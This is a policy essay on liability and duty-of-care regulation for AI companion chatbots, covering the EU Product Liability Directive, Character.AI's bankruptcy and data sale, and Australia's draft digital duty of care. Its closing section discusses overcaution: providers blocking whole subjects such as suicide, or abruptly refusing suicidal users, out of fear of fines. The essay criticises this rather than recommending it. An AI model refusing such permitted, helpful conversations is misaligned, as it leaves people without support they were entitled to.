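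The EU has settled much of this question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. A claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but judges may presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. This could help a user who has their chat logs but can't access the model or the company's tests.

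### When the defendant is bankrupt

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over minors' deaths, but the timing alone does not show that the lawsuits caused its failure. It had also stopped offering its main feature to minors and had high computing costs.

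A company's bankruptcy limits what a lawsuit against it can achieve. In the US, bankruptcy automatically pauses most private claims. States can usually continue to enforce consumer protection laws, but they cannot simply collect a money judgment ahead of other creditors. A court can also approve the sale of the business free of many old claims, and injured users may then have to seek payment from the proceeds.

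The sale also raised a problem because a companion company's most valuable assets include what people have confided. Called It reports that 42 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to stop the sale of users' chats. In December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stated that the winning bid was more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer would receive the service and adults' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

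The bid was less than a third of the maximum Australian fine in the earlier example. A large penalty does little to deter a company that has no money, and it may come after the founders and investors have left. Lawmakers could require companion providers to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to ask about age checks and crisis protocols before anyone is hurt. They may find the risk hard to price, though, because so few cases have been decided.

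### The case for an open-ended duty

Fraser and colleagues compare the harms of companion chatbots to pollution. The provider keeps the money from long, intimate conversations, while users, families and public services deal with the resulting distress and isolation. No one at the company has to intend this, because the market rewards it. Banning specific outputs does not remove that incentive.

Fraser and colleagues appeal to a principle found in many areas of law, that people who gain power from others' reliance on them, such as trustees and employers, usually owe those others duties in return. They argue that a company selling friendship to lonely people benefits from this kind of reliance, so it should have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests.

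The second half of that duty is much more demanding than the Australian law. A provider could make its app safe in eSafety's sense and still sell an expensive subscription to a man who would be better off calling his brother. A duty to serve his interests might forbid that sale, or at least the message that persuaded him. Fraser and colleagues do not explain how a court would identify a user's best interests when the user wants the subscription.

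They also want a general duty to add to specific rules, with regulators and companies updating the guidance together. The Australian law will instead replace the codes with a general duty. Fraser and colleagues considered those codes the most balanced of the systems they compared. Their paper discloses that one of them, Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with eSafety. If the guidance that eSafety writes before the duty begins drops the codes' plain requirements, such as crisis information on companion apps, small companies may do less than they do now.

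### Vagueness and over-removal

Providers object that they cannot comply with a duty whose limits they do not know, and Senator Sarah Henderson made this complaint about the Australian bill. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* adds that the draft gave the communications minister too much power. The minister could add new kinds of harmful material. Parliament could reject such a decision, but Mallesons notes that companies could challenge it in court only for legal errors, not because it was a bad decision.

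UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, makes the opposite criticism, that the draft is narrow compared with the EU's Digital Services Act, which also addresses risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights, including free expression. If the duty expressly required providers to protect free expression too, it would answer part of the Coalition's complaint.

Pressure for certainty can lead to narrower duties, as in the UK. According to Fraser and colleagues, the UK began with the idea of a broad duty and ended with fairly specific rules that protect a company from liability if it follows them. Under Australia's draft, by contrast, following eSafety's guidelines would not guarantee compliance. Providers would have less certainty, but the company in the opening example could not defend itself by pointing to a protocol it knew did not work.

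Vague duties can also make companies block too much. Suppose a provider believes that letting adults discuss suicidal feelings at length creates a 1% chance each year of a $100 million fine. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If those conversations earn the company less than that in Australia, it saves money by blocking the subject, even if most people who raise it find the conversation helpful. Mallesons expects that the threat of fines may lead some services to restrict content that does not cause the harms the law targets.

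Under the draft, the duty would not require action on "lawful communications occurring in private solely between consenting adults". This protection for private speech may not cover a conversation with a chatbot, because only one participant is an adult, so a provider could not safely rely on it.

This is a serious objection, but it applies more strongly to a ban on certain material than to a duty of care. A provider can also cause foreseeable harm by refusing to talk to a suicidal user or deleting his companion overnight, and a properly written duty would require it to consider that danger too. The rule that one bad conversation does not prove a breach also reduces the pressure to block whole subjects, because it directs courts to look at how well the company tests its product and fixes problems. eSafety could reinforce this by stating in its guidance that abruptly refusing to discuss suicide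 is a safety failure.
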